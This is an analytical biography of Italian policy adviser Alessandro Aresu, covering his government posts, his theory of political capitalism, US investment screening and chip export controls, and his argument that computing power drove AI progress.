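# Alessandro Aresu: Career and Work on Political Capitalism, Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence

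## Education, government posts and publications

Alessandro Aresu is an Italian policy adviser and writer from Cagliari, Sardinia. He studied philosophy, has worked for several Italian ministries and on the staff of Prime Minister Mario Draghi, and writes about how governments use trade, finance and technology to serve national security. Most of his books since 2020 deal with the rivalry between the United States and China.

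### Education

*Alessandro Aresu*, an interview in the Cagliari daily *L'Unione Sarda*, introduces Aresu as a philosopher of law and names three teachers. Massimo Cacciari is a philosopher and former mayor of Venice. Guido Rossi, who died in 2017, was a company lawyer and former chairman of Consob, Italy's stock-market regulator. Enzo Bianchi founded the monastic community of Bose, in Piedmont, and writes on scripture. Rossi's influence is the easiest to guess at, since some of Aresu's early work was on corporate governance and appeared in *Rivista delle Società*, a journal of company law.

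Neither the interview nor the short institutional profiles of him name his university or degree. A reasonable guess is that he studied at Vita-Salute San Raffaele University in Milan, where Cacciari and Rossi both taught in the 2000s.

Aresu met Lucio Caracciolo, the founding editor of the geopolitics review *Limes*, while studying philosophy. In an interview, he traces his interest in geopolitics to that time, "more than 15 years" earlier. The interview must have taken place between October 2022 and July 2023, because Draghi had already left office and Aresu gives the age of Morris Chang, founder of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as 91. Aresu's interest therefore began no later than 2008, well before any of his government posts with a known date.

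### Government posts

Career officials run the permanent departments of an Italian ministry, while a small group of offices works directly for the minister. Italian law calls these *uffici di diretta collaborazione* (offices of direct collaboration). A chief of cabinet coordinates them, a legislative office prepares the minister's bills and decrees, and a technical secretariat supplies analysis and helps turn the minister's aims into proposals that the departments can carry out. The minister chooses the staff, who normally leave when the minister does. Most of Aresu's known government work has been of this kind, working directly for the officeholder rather than running a department.

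In 2015 he was working in the technical secretariat of the economy minister, at that time Pier Carlo Padoan. The evidence is Comune di Modena's *Profilo di Alessandro Aresu*, a short biography in English and Italian from the city of Modena. By then he had also advised the Prime Minister's office, the foreign ministry, and the ministry that at the time covered schools, universities and research. He had sat on government committees on three subjects:

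- attracting foreign investment to Italy
- "finance for growth", meaning measures to help companies raise money from investors and rely less on bank loans
- reform of the public administration

The Modena profile gives no dates for any of this. His author page at the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris research association, lists more than ten years of government service and describes his book on artificial intelligence as unfinished. The book came out in 2024, so his service must have begun by 2014 at the latest.

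The investment committee's purpose was to attract foreign investment to Italy, and in 2015 Aresu had a book on the subject forthcoming. A major theme of his later work is investment screening, governments' power to block such investment on security grounds.

In October 2014 Aresu joined the board of the Italian Space Agency, the public body that runs Italy's space programme and manages its part in European missions. Unlike his work as a ministerial adviser, which only involved making recommendations, the board seat gave him shared responsibility for the agency's budget and plans. He was still on the board at the time of the Modena profile. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques lists the seat among his past posts, but neither source says when he left.

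Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, was prime minister from February 2021 to October 2022. Aresu served on his staff, according to L'Unione Sarda, and the Groupe d'études géopolitiques gives his title as "counselor". Neither source gives his start date or the issues he handled.

Aresu stayed in government work after Giorgia Meloni's right-wing coalition took over in October 2022. He told L'Unione Sarda that he was also working with the new government "on universities, research, technology". He worked for the Ministry of University and Research, and the Groupe d'études géopolitiques gives his title there as "chief of policy staff".

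That English title has no obvious Italian original. The ministry (MUR) lists the offices around its minister in *Uffici di diretta collaborazione*. They include a cabinet office, a diplomatic adviser, a legislative office, a press office and a technical secretariat, but none is called a policy staff. The technical secretariat is the closest match. Another official headed it from May 2021 until 4 October 2022, according to a CV published by Area Science Park (2023), a public research body in Trieste. Aresu could have succeeded him under Meloni, though no source confirms this.

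In *Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, the reviewer Piercamillo Falasca (2024) instead calls Aresu a consultant to both the Draghi and the Meloni governments. In an Italian ministry, a consultant is an outside expert with a personal appointment. The June 2026 version of the university ministry's published list, MUR's *Elenco degli incarichi a tempo determinato conferiti a esperti o consulenti*, includes 26 people who advise the minister, Anna Maria Bernini, on matters from disability to relations with the European Union. Some work unpaid, and two receive €120,000 a year. Most of the appointments run until the government's term ends.

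Aresu is not among the 26. He may still work at the ministry, because the list leaves out regular staff, which would include a chief of policy staff. But he was probably never one of Bernini's outside consultants, since the list still includes people whose appointments ended as long ago as January 2023. Falasca most likely used "consultant" loosely, for a staff post.

It is unclear whether he still holds that post. The most recent description of him, in Giornale di Brescia's *Aresu* (2026), an interview of 21 November, lists him as a geopolitical analyst, scientific adviser of *Limes* and former adviser to Draghi, but doesn't mention the ministry. The omission is weak evidence that he has left, because newspapers shorten biographies and would usually mention his work for Draghi before a ministry job. The latest firm evidence that he held the post is the Groupe d'études géopolitiques page,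 from 2024 or earlier.

Aresu has worked for governments with quite different politics. Padoan belonged to a centre-left cabinet, Draghi led a coalition of nearly all the large parties, and Meloni's party had been the main one to stay in opposition to Draghi. The move from Draghi's government to Meloni's was a smaller political change than it looks, because Bernini comes from Forza Italia, a centre-right party that had backed Draghi. Still, Aresu's record is more that of a specialist whom successive governments found useful than of a party loyalist.

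His influence is much harder to judge, because ministers sign what advisers draft and recommend, and the drafts rarely become public. None of these profiles connects Aresu with a particular law or decision. His career is good evidence that he has seen from the inside how a state handles investment and research policy, but it does little to show that Italian policy followed his ideas. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques includes the usual notice that his opinions are strictly personal, so his books and articles can't be taken as the ministries' views either.

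### Limes, Le Grand Continent and the Scuola di Politiche

Aresu's longest-running commitment outside government is to *Limes*, a review that Caracciolo helped to found in 1993 and edited for decades. Each issue covers one theme or region, and the review is known for its maps. In 2015 Aresu's work for it covered geoeconomics (the use of economic means for political ends), political risk, and the politics and economy of Europe.

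The Comune di Modena profile calls Aresu a "board member" of *Limes* in its English text but *consigliere scientifico*, scientific adviser, in the Italian. The Italian title is more reliable, since it also appears in L'Unione Sarda, Giornale di Brescia and *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a catalogue entry on New Italian Books, a website that presents Italian books to foreign publishers. The confusion probably comes from *consigliere*, which can mean either an adviser or a board member. Aresu did serve on the board of the Space Agency.

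Aresu writes for *Le Grand Continent*, an online review of politics and geopolitics, and co-directed one of its series. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques publishes the review in Paris, in French and several other languages. Aresu's books are in Italian, and the review gives him readers outside Italy.

New Italian Books names Aresu as scientific director, the person in charge of teaching content, of the Scuola di Politiche, a school of politics and public policy for young people. Enrico Letta, a former centre-left prime minister, founded the school in 2015. The entry dates from June 2025, but its biography of Aresu looks several years older because it lists a 2018 book among his "latest publications" and does not mention Draghi. He was therefore scientific director at some point around 2018 to 2020, and may or may not still hold the post.

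### Books

Aresu wrote mainly for specialists before publishing the books that made him well known. Besides the articles on corporate governance, the Comune di Modena profile mentions his studies in *Nomos & Khaos*, an annual report on strategic affairs from Nomisma, a research institute in Bologna. His books include the following.

| Year | Title | Co-author | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *L'interesse nazionale. La bussola dell'Italia* (The National Interest: Italy's Compass) | Luca Gori | il Mulino |
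| 2020 | *Le potenze del capitalismo politico. Stati Uniti e Cina* (The Powers of Political Capitalism: The United States and China) | none | La nave di Teseo |
| 2022 | *Il dominio del XXI secolo. Cina, Stati Uniti e la guerra invisibile sulla tecnologia* (The Dominion of the 21st Century: China, the United States and the Invisible War on Technology) | none | Feltrinelli |
| 2022 | *I cancelli del cielo* (The Gates of Heaven), on the economics and politics of space | Raffaele Mauro | Luiss University Press |
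| 2024 | *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence) | none | Feltrinelli |
| 2025 | *La Cina ha vinto* (China Has Won) | none | Feltrinelli |

Aresu told Giornale di Brescia that he has followed the technological contest between the United States and China since Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015, and that he first covered it in depth in his 2020 book. His 2022 book moved on to semiconductors and their supply chains, a step he described to L'Unione Sarda as "a natural evolution" of his research. He said that without studying such things, one ends up talking in the abstract.

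Of Aresu's two latest books, *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* is much longer, at 576 pages, and tells much of its story through the lives of scientists and entrepreneurs. *La Cina ha vinto* is closer to an extended essay, with 144 pages according to a Heos.it notice from the month it appeared (*La Cina ha vinto*, 2025).

Falasca's review translates the 2024 book's Italian title as *Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*. New Italian Books lists no foreign edition and gives a contact at Feltrinelli for foreign rights.

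In 2026 Aresu still spoke to general audiences about these subjects. On 14 August he discussed artificial intelligence with the journalist Christian Rocca at a book festival in Cortina d'Ampezzo. The recording is available in Radio Radicale's *Una Montagna di Libri Estate 2026* (2026). The organisers had turned the title of his latest book into a question, "La Cina ha già vinto?" (Has China already won?). In November a peace festival in Brescia announced a public lecture by him on the geopolitics of technology.

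## Political capitalism and the growth of national security

In *Le potenze del capitalismo politico* (2020), Aresu developed his interest in foreign investment into a general account of the rivalry between the United States and China. The book takes its central term from the German sociologist Max Weber, who used "political capitalism", or "politically oriented capitalism", to describe ancient economies where political power and business depended closely on each other. Aresu gives this definition in an interview in *Le Grand Continent*, *Capitalismes politiques en guerre* (Aresu, de Catheu and Gressani, 2023). Roman tax farming is a standard example. Private contractors bid for the right to collect a province's taxes and kept whatever they raised above the bid, so their profit came from the state's power to coerce people rather than from selling goods in a market.

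### What Aresu means by the term

Aresu told Valentina Reda in the interview *Geopolitica dell'Intelligenza artificiale* (2024) that Weber saw modern capitalism as a break with that older mixture of politics and business. In Aresu's reading, Weber and the economists Werner Sombart and Joseph Schumpeter placed capitalism mainly in the period up to the nineteenth century and were unsure whether the bureaucratic economies of the twentieth were still capitalist.

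Aresu sees the older mixture of politics and capitalism in today's market economies too. He points to governments' use of trade, finance and technology for political ends, and to their lists of strategic industries and of "enemy" companies, identified by location or owner. He also cites rivalry in the international bodies that set technical standards, and the growing power of national-security officials over economic freedoms.

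He told Gressani that this differs in depth from economic nationalism, but didn't explain the difference at length. One possible difference is that economic nationalism favours a country's own companies, usually with tariffs or subsidies, whereas security controls often cost them money. For example, in September 2017 President Donald Trump stopped Canyon Bridge, an investment fund with Chinese government money, from buying the American chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion, even though Lattice wanted the sale.

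The economist Branko Milanović uses "political capitalism" in a different sense. In the book *Capitalism, Alone*, it is China's system, which competes with the "liberal capitalism" of the West. Marusic and Sibarium (2020), introducing an interview with him, summarize his argument as a warning that liberal capitalism will not automatically win. Carlini, in *Branko Milanovic, capitalismo contro capitalismo*, lists the features Milanović considers essential to political capitalism: an efficient, technocratic bureaucracy that must deliver growth to justify its rule, and the absence of the rule of law. In O Cafezinho's *Prof. Branko Milanovic, The Graduate Center, CUNY*, Milanović said that the system's selling point is efficiency, because it can do without institutions that slow growth.

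Milanović treats the United States as the opposite of political capitalism, while Aresu treats it as one of the two leading cases, as the subtitle of his book (*Stati Uniti e Cina*) indicates. Aresu can therefore apply the term to a country with independent courts and contested elections, but he has to stretch Weber's idea to do so. Carlini quotes that idea as the use of political power to reach economic goals, whereas much of what Aresu describes is the reverse, with governments using markets and suppliers to reach political goals. A strict Weberian could reply that "geoeconomics", which Aresu was already covering for *Limes* in 2015, is the better word.

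### The argument

Aresu told Reda that competition between the United States and China was intensifying and that new technologies were changing both economic relations and the balance of power. He therefore expected "national security" to expand from one factor among others into the distinctive political feature of the period, one that "devours" politics.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if technology also makes it harder to say where security ends. Aresu had made that argument in late 2018 in *Geopolitica della protezione*, an essay in *Limes*. He argued that connecting household appliances, vehicles and public utilities to the internet makes more infrastructure "critical". Every connected device is a possible way in for an attacker, which gives governments a reason to intervene in industries they used to leave alone.

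Even with that step added, the conclusion contains two claims, and the second is much stronger than the first. The first is that the scope of national security has widened, which can be checked against the lists of industries and products that governments control. The second is that national security outweighs every other political matter, including wages, immigration and taxes, and the premises give little support for it.

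Aresu follows the process through four legal instruments: sanctions, investment screening, export controls and industrial policy. The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, shows how sanctions and export controls can work together. In 2016 the US government accused ZTE of breaking American sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and in 2017 the company agreed to a fine and other conditions. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had broken the conditions and barred it from buying from American suppliers for seven years. ZTE could not make its products without American chips, and announced within weeks that it was ceasing operations. Trump intervened at the request of China's president, Xi Jinping, and in June the department eased the penalty on condition that ZTE accept an American-appointed monitor.

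### How the United States screens foreign investment

The *Limes* essay draws on a longer study that Aresu wrote with M. Negro, also called *Geopolitica della protezione*, which the Fondazione Verso l'Europa published in November 2018. The study analyses the law behind the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury secretary. In the essay, Aresu divides "protection" into three kinds: protecting citizens from technology, bargaining between big technology companies and states, and state control of investment. Most of the 2020 book's account of political capitalism develops from the third kind.

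A CFIUS review now goes roughly as follows.

1. The buyer and the target company notify the committee. This is usually voluntary, but a 2018 law made it compulsory for some deals, such as certain purchases of companies with sensitive technology. The committee can also take up a deal that nobody reported, even after completion.
2. Intelligence agencies assess the threat from the buyer. The committee considers what weakness the purchase would expose and how much harm could follow. It has 45 days.
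3. If doubts remain, the committee investigates for another 45 days. It can approve the deal on conditions, for example that the new owner has no access to certain data or sites.
4. If no conditions would be enough, the committee can refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. Many buyers withdraw before that point.

President Gerald Ford created the committee by executive order in 1975, when Congress was worried mainly about the fast-growing investments of oil-exporting countries. It had little power at first. By the 1980s the concern had shifted to Japan, and in 1986 Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneer of the American chip industry. A Pentagon official warned that the country might end up with no semiconductor industry. Congress responded in 1988 with the Exon-Florio amendment, which allowed the president to block foreign takeovers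 that endanger national security. A Chinese bid for an American oil company and a Dubai company's purchase of port operations, both from 2005, led to another reform in 2007.

The essay's next cases involve chips and China. In December 2016 President Barack Obama blocked a Chinese fund from acquiring the American business of Aixtron, a German company, and the fund dropped its €670 million bid for the whole firm. In March 2018 Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm for $117 billion. His stated concern was that a weakened Qualcomm would let China dominate the standards for 5G mobile networks. That October the Treasury named 27 industries for closer screening under the 2018 law, including aircraft, batteries and biotechnology research.

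None of these laws defines national security precisely. Aresu explains this by saying that national security, for an empire, "is what it wants it to be". Radici (2023), in *Investimenti diretti esteri, innovazione locale e sicurezza nazionale*, reviews several comparative studies that find the same vagueness in other countries' rules. According to *Il controllo degli investimenti esteri nell'ordinamento dell'Unione europea* (2026), national authorities in the EU increasingly use their discretion over foreign investment to pursue wider policy aims.

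Italy was tightening its own system, the golden power, in the same period. The Italian intelligence service (Sistema di informazione per la sicurezza della Repubblica) ran a course on it for government officials in October and November 2018, while Aresu was finishing his study. Both Italy and the EU changed their rules in 2019. The study was therefore well timed, but it described a change already under way in several capitals.

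### Is any of this new?

Aresu took the idea to a French-speaking audience in January 2023 with *Capitalismes politiques en guerre* (Political Capitalisms at War), a weekly series in *Le Grand Continent* that he directed with Louis de Catheu, an analyst at a French public institution. The first texts they announced included the historian Chris Miller on chips, Agathe Desmarais on sanctions and a conversation with Milanović. The heading was still in use in April 2026, for *Trump est-il en train de transformer le capitalisme européen ?* (Vallée, 2026). Policy circles in Italy were also reading him. Aspen Institute's *The Future of NATO* (2021) lists his 2020 article "Capire il capitalismo politico" (Understanding Political Capitalism) as background reading.

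In the opening interview, Gressani raised the objection that states have always mixed security with economics, and Aresu largely agreed. In the nineteenth century, Britain restricted the export of technology and the movement of skilled workers to protect its industrial lead. After the First World War, the Allied blockade became the model for the League of Nations' sanctions. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited sales to communist countries through CoCom, a committee that coordinated their export controls.

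He replies that the years from the Soviet collapse to the mid-2010s were different. Western elites then believed that trade would make countries peaceful and that technology benefited all humanity. They expected World Trade Organization membership to liberalise China and Russia. In 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail jelly to a wall.

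Other researchers put the turning point at about the same time. Radici finds that most European and North American legislators tolerated the political effects of foreign investment until the mid-2010s. Warlouzet (2026), in *The Resurgence of the Community Approach in the Twenty-First Century*, also dates the return of protectionism to the mid-2010s. But the reply implies that political capitalism came back after a break of about 25 years, which is a weaker claim than saying it defines our period. The historian Arnaud Orain sees a recurring pattern. A review of his work in La Vie des idées (2025) describes three eras of a closed, militarised "capitalism of finitude", the first beginning in the sixteenth century and the latest in the early 2010s. The break was also incomplete, since the port and oil cases of 2005 fall in the middle of it.

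Aresu gave a better answer when Reda asked him about a new cold war. China is the largest manufacturer for the world market, while the Soviet Union was never a major one. CoCom restricted trade between blocs that did fairly little business with each other, whereas today's controls restrict supply chains that companies on both sides depend on, so the same instruments affect many more firms. *Capitalismo politico* (Poli and Brugnatelli, 2024) takes a similar middle position, that politics has been part of capitalism since its beginnings but its present form has new features.

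Explanations of the cause also differ. De Catheu cited the rise of a China that never separated political power from business, large trade imbalances, and demand for the raw materials needed for the energy transition. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022) put much more weight on the first. In their account, the Chinese Communist Party extended its authority inside companies and blurred the line between state and private capital, and tighter investment reviews abroad were part of the backlash. This explains the timing well but not the Fairchild case, in which the US government reacted in much the same way to a private company from an allied democracy. Aresu's broader explanation, that the United States guards its technological lead against any serious challenger, covers both cases.

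### The US chip rule of November 2026

Aresu told Reda that the state of the competition between the two countries proves him right. But a government can call almost anything a security matter, so a fair test of his thesis needs results that would contradict it. One such result would be a lasting cut in governments' lists of controlled technologies while the rivalry continued. It would also count against him if officials regularly gave up controls whenever business or a trade deal required it, because commerce would then decide the outcome even if officials still cited security. Trump's rescue of ZTE is an example of such a concession.

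US chip export policy provided more such evidence in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A rule published on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) then made it possible to sell some advanced chips to China, provided that shipments of a product to China did not exceed half of those to American customers.

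The rule of 19 November 2026 goes in the opposite direction. The United States had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre, for instance in Malaysia.

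The new rule closes much of that gap, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster by current standards, would reach it. Operators can't stay below the threshold by spreading the work across linked sites, and the licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers later.

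This fits Aresu's account closely. The United States has moved from controlling an object to controlling a service, and the control depends on who owns the customer, as in his description of "enemy" companies. Security officials also had an unusually direct part in making the rule. BIS (2026) announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The Treasury has security duties as well as economic ones, since it chairs CFIUS and administers sanctions.

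Some details fit less well. The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the United States has replaced a broader system with a narrower one. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which looks a lot like ordinary economic nationalism. Singapore's inclusion recalls a prediction in the *Limes* essay that Washington might act against Asian investors working with Chinese capital, including Singapore's state funds. But the official reason in 2026 was the risk that chips would be diverted.

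Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the controls since 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts" but with a clear long-term trend, which supports the claim that the scope of national security is widening. Even the permissive January rule imposed heavy supervision, including laboratory tests of every shipment and a list of remote users from China and several other countries, according to the Federal Register. The stronger claim, that security now prevails over other interests, depends on how many exceptions the government grants. Data centres that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If BIS approves most of their applications, commercial interests will have kept more influence than Aresu's thesis allows.

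## From semiconductors to artificial intelligence

An export control hurts its target only if the target can't buy the same thing elsewhere. That depends on how many companies make the product, which countries they are in, and how long a newcomer would need to catch up. A writer on law and security therefore has a practical reason to study companies, which is why Aresu remarked that discussing power without supply chains is abstract. He told Reda that his books approach political capitalism through legal instruments and through technology companies. He listed eleven companies he had studied closely, including the Dutch machine maker ASML, the American chip designer Nvidia and TSMC.

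### The invisible war

The subtitle of *Il dominio del XXI secolo* (2022) refers to an "invisible war on technology". Aresu told L'Unione Sarda that part of this war is invisible because it involves processes too small to see. His examples are plasma etching, in which an electrically charged gas carves patterns into silicon, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, in which light prints those patterns. He also uses "invisible" to describe companies and people that hardly anyone has heard of, although they "determine the direction of the world". This second meaning has become less apt than the first, since few people would now call Nvidia obscure.

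In *Cina-Usa*, the sociologist Paolo Perulli (2023) called the book the best study of geopolitics then available in Italy. He pointed out that Aresu never discusses a direct military war between the two powers, only a permanent technological one.

### From Nvidia's design to a data centre

Nvidia, for example, designs AI chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers design each chip with specialised software, mostly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and send TSMC files that describe the layout of tens of billions of transistors. TSMC builds the chip layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, in a process that takes months. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, etches the areas that the pattern leaves uncovered and adds new material.

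The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second and turns them into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fortieth that of green light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of these mirrors.

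TSMC then cuts up the wafer and mounts the chips next to stacks of fast memory, most of which come from South Korea. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the result into servers. Nvidia's newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a complete rack with 72 graphics processors. This is what Aresu means when he says Nvidia now produces "systems" rather than chips and acts as a sort of head of its supply chain. Finally, a data-centre operator installs the racks and supplies electricity, cooling and network connections.

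Governments have intervened at nearly every stage.

| Stage | What a government can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Require a licence for sales | The United States did this for sales to China in May 2025, and withdrew the requirement in July |
| Lithography | Refuse an export licence | The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019 |
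| Manufacturing | Bar factories that use American tools from serving a customer | A US rule of 2020 ended TSMC's production for the Chinese company Huawei |
| Memory | Restrict exports | The United States restricted sales of advanced memory to China in December 2024 |
| Ownership | Block or delay a takeover | Nvidia needed China's approval to buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network equipment, in 2020 |
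| Finished chips and data centres | Require a licence for sale or remote use | US chip rules since October 2022, including the rule of November 2026 |

Governments also put pressure on buyers. Perulli mentions that in 2022 Washington told Apple not to buy memory chips from China's Yangtze Memory.

Some of these controls are stronger than others. An EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running, so governments can easily track each one. Finished chips fit in a suitcase, and smugglers and middlemen can resell them. The best place to interrupt the supply chain is therefore far upstream of the product that the government worries about. The United States can't enforce the controls alone, because the most important machine is Dutch and the most important factories are Taiwanese. Its influence over both comes from the American parts and tools they depend on.

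### Morris Chang and the dependence on Taiwan

Chang was born in China in 1931, spent 25 years at the American company Texas Instruments and founded TSMC in 1987. He intended TSMC to manufacture other firms' designs and sell no chips of its own. Customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor, and a start-up could enter the business without paying for a factory. Nvidia, founded in 1993, relied on this arrangement as it grew.

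Aresu called Chang "the Messi of microchips, a few years older" and credited him with building an ecosystem in which universities, research centres and customers work closely together. He returned to the subject in his 2024 book, in a passage that Perulli quotes at the start of a later review, writing that "the lord of the machines is the servant", a phrase that borrows from Hegel's account of master and servant. The manufacturer in Taiwan reproduces its customers' ideas exactly, and gains power over them by serving them so well.

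In Aresu's view, Taiwan is a victim of this success, because the world can't depend so heavily on a place with an uncertain political status. China claims the island. Some Taiwanese hope the dependence protects them, since a war would cut off everyone's supply of chips, including China's. Both views could be right, because the dependence could make a war less likely but much more damaging if it comes.

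Reducing reliance on Taiwan is slow because moving one factory relocates only one stage of production. TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, but it still had to send the wafers to Taiwan for packaging.

### A history of AI told through lives

Aresu described *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2024) to Reda as the third book in his series on political capitalism. It starts from the semiconductor supply chain and tells the business history of AI, with Nvidia as its central company.

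Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, was born in Taiwan and emigrated to the United States as a child. Falasca describes Huang's life as the thread of the book, running from video games to self-driving cars and computational biology. Drawing a three-dimensional scene in a video game requires many simple calculations that don't depend on one another, so Nvidia built graphics processing units (GPUs) that perform them in parallel. GPUs also suit AI because training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and that work can be split up in the same way.

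Aresu sees Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, as the person who best represents the role of data. She led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London, sold it to Google and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aresu admires his conviction that a leading AI company could grow by drawing on European talent.

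Less famous people appear too. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, studied at a research institute in Lugano that owes its existence to Angelo Dalle Molle, the businessman behind the artichoke liqueur Cynar. Eyal Waldman, the founder of Mellanox, wanted to sell to both the United States and China. His daughter was killed in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

Biography fits awkwardly with a thesis about infrastructure, because if factories and capital explain the rise of AI, someone else might have done what Huang did. Aresu partly avoids the problem by using the lives as evidence about migration. He points out to Reda that people born in Taiwan lead both Nvidia and its competitor AMD, and that the heads of Google's parent company and Microsoft were born in India. He concludes that the United States attracts talent more strongly than any other country. But the book follows people who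 succeeded, which makes it hard to tell what set them apart from those who tried the same things and failed.

Nvidia announced that Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November 2026. Nvidia's performance without him should eventually give some idea of how much the company depended on him.

### Data, computing power and capital

Aresu's main claim in the interview with Reda is that the leap in AI came "partly from data and largely from computing infrastructure". He thinks people overrate algorithms because they like the idea of a philosopher's stone, an "ultimate algorithm". He says the basic techniques are about forty years old, with later improvements such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He acknowledges that this is also Nvidia's view and serves its interests, but says the company is right "for now".

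In 2012, for example, three researchers in Toronto trained a neural network on 1.2 million of Li's photographs, using two Nvidia graphics cards made for gamers. It misidentified about 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the runner-up in that year's contest. The data and the hardware were new. The type of network dated from the 1980s, although the researchers had introduced several new techniques for training it.

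Aresu says that a "scaling law" guides investment in this infrastructure. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error, L, falls smoothly as the computing used to train it, C, increases, roughly as L ∝ C^−0.05. Ten times as much computing lowers the error by about 11%. The improvement is small but predictable, so a company can decide in advance how much to spend.

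Aresu argues that this leads to concentration. More powerful infrastructure needs more capital, which favours the companies that already have it, and their lead brings in more business and more capital. Venture capital, the traditional way to fund a start-up in Silicon Valley, often can't provide enough. He expected an American oligopoly and a smaller Chinese one, both dependent on the same wider industry of chips and data centres. He therefore considers American antitrust law one of the two truly political questions about AI. The other is the relation between capital and labour, since digital life still depends on the workers of Foxconn and similar companies.

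A few months earlier he had given algorithms more weight. In 2024 Egea published *Il nuovo fuoco*, the Italian edition of Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie's *The New Fire*, with an introduction by Aresu titled *Gli Stati Uniti e la geopolitica nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*. He adopts the book's image of three "sparks" (data, algorithms and computing power) and writes that algorithms and computing power had accelerated impressively since 2022. He also notes that a reader of the original could have expected Google's own AI chips to end Nvidia's lead, but that the opposite had happened "for now". The introduction begins and ends with an electric toothbrush that its maker advertised as having AI.

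### What the reviewers thought

Reviewers liked the storytelling. Falasca called the use of biographies one of the book's most original features. Laura Testoni (2024), reviewing it in an Italian librarians' journal, was impressed by the range and authority of the sources. She recommended the book to librarians who want to explain how AI came about instead of just demonstrating tools. She disagreed with Aresu mainly over European regulation, which he treats as an obstacle and she considers non-negotiable.

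Perulli was more critical this time. In *Aresu: i signori delle macchine* (2024), he praised the portraits but found the book too optimistic about technology, or at least too "realist". He thought it lacked warnings that generative AI could increase inequality and spread disinformation, as well as the researcher Kate Crawford's work on AI's use of natural resources. The pages on Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel disappointed him.

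Judging by the interview, the criticism about resources is only half fair, since Aresu talks at length there about the water and electricity that data centres need. But he discusses them as inputs to secure, whereas Crawford treats their use as damage. He told Reda that he has no specific expertise on employment and had been cautious about it in the book, which concedes part of Perulli's point. None of the three reviewers examines whether computing power explains the leap.

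### Testing the claim about computing power

Kaplan and McCandlish, who helped establish the scaling law and later co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, now emphasise algorithms. On 4 December 2026 McCandlish wrote that much of the recent jump in capabilities came from better algorithms, according to the Taiwanese daily *Liberty Times* (自由時報, 2026). He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the industry's most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform that many operations in 100 days, and several companies had more chips than that in 2024. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published the same day, Kaplan discussed reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. *Liberty Times* reports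 that he credited its large-scale use with a clear gain in practical abilities, but that Anthropic has not published detailed figures on how much each technique contributed.

This makes Aresu's claim a weaker explanation of recent progress. If 2026's models are far better than those of 2024 without enormous training runs, then much of the improvement came from knowing how to use the chips. His remark about forty-year-old research also looks too dismissive.

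His claim holds up better for the period he was describing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which covers 2012 to 2023, found rapid algorithmic progress but an even larger contribution from increased computing.

The two causes are also hard to separate. Many new algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that much of the apparently steady past progress was of this kind. The gains from a single design change, such as the transformer, kept growing as computing grew, and researchers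 mistook them for a series of new inventions. Some of the progress credited to algorithms is therefore due to infrastructure. This supports Aresu's argument less for 2026, though, if training runs were no longer growing much.

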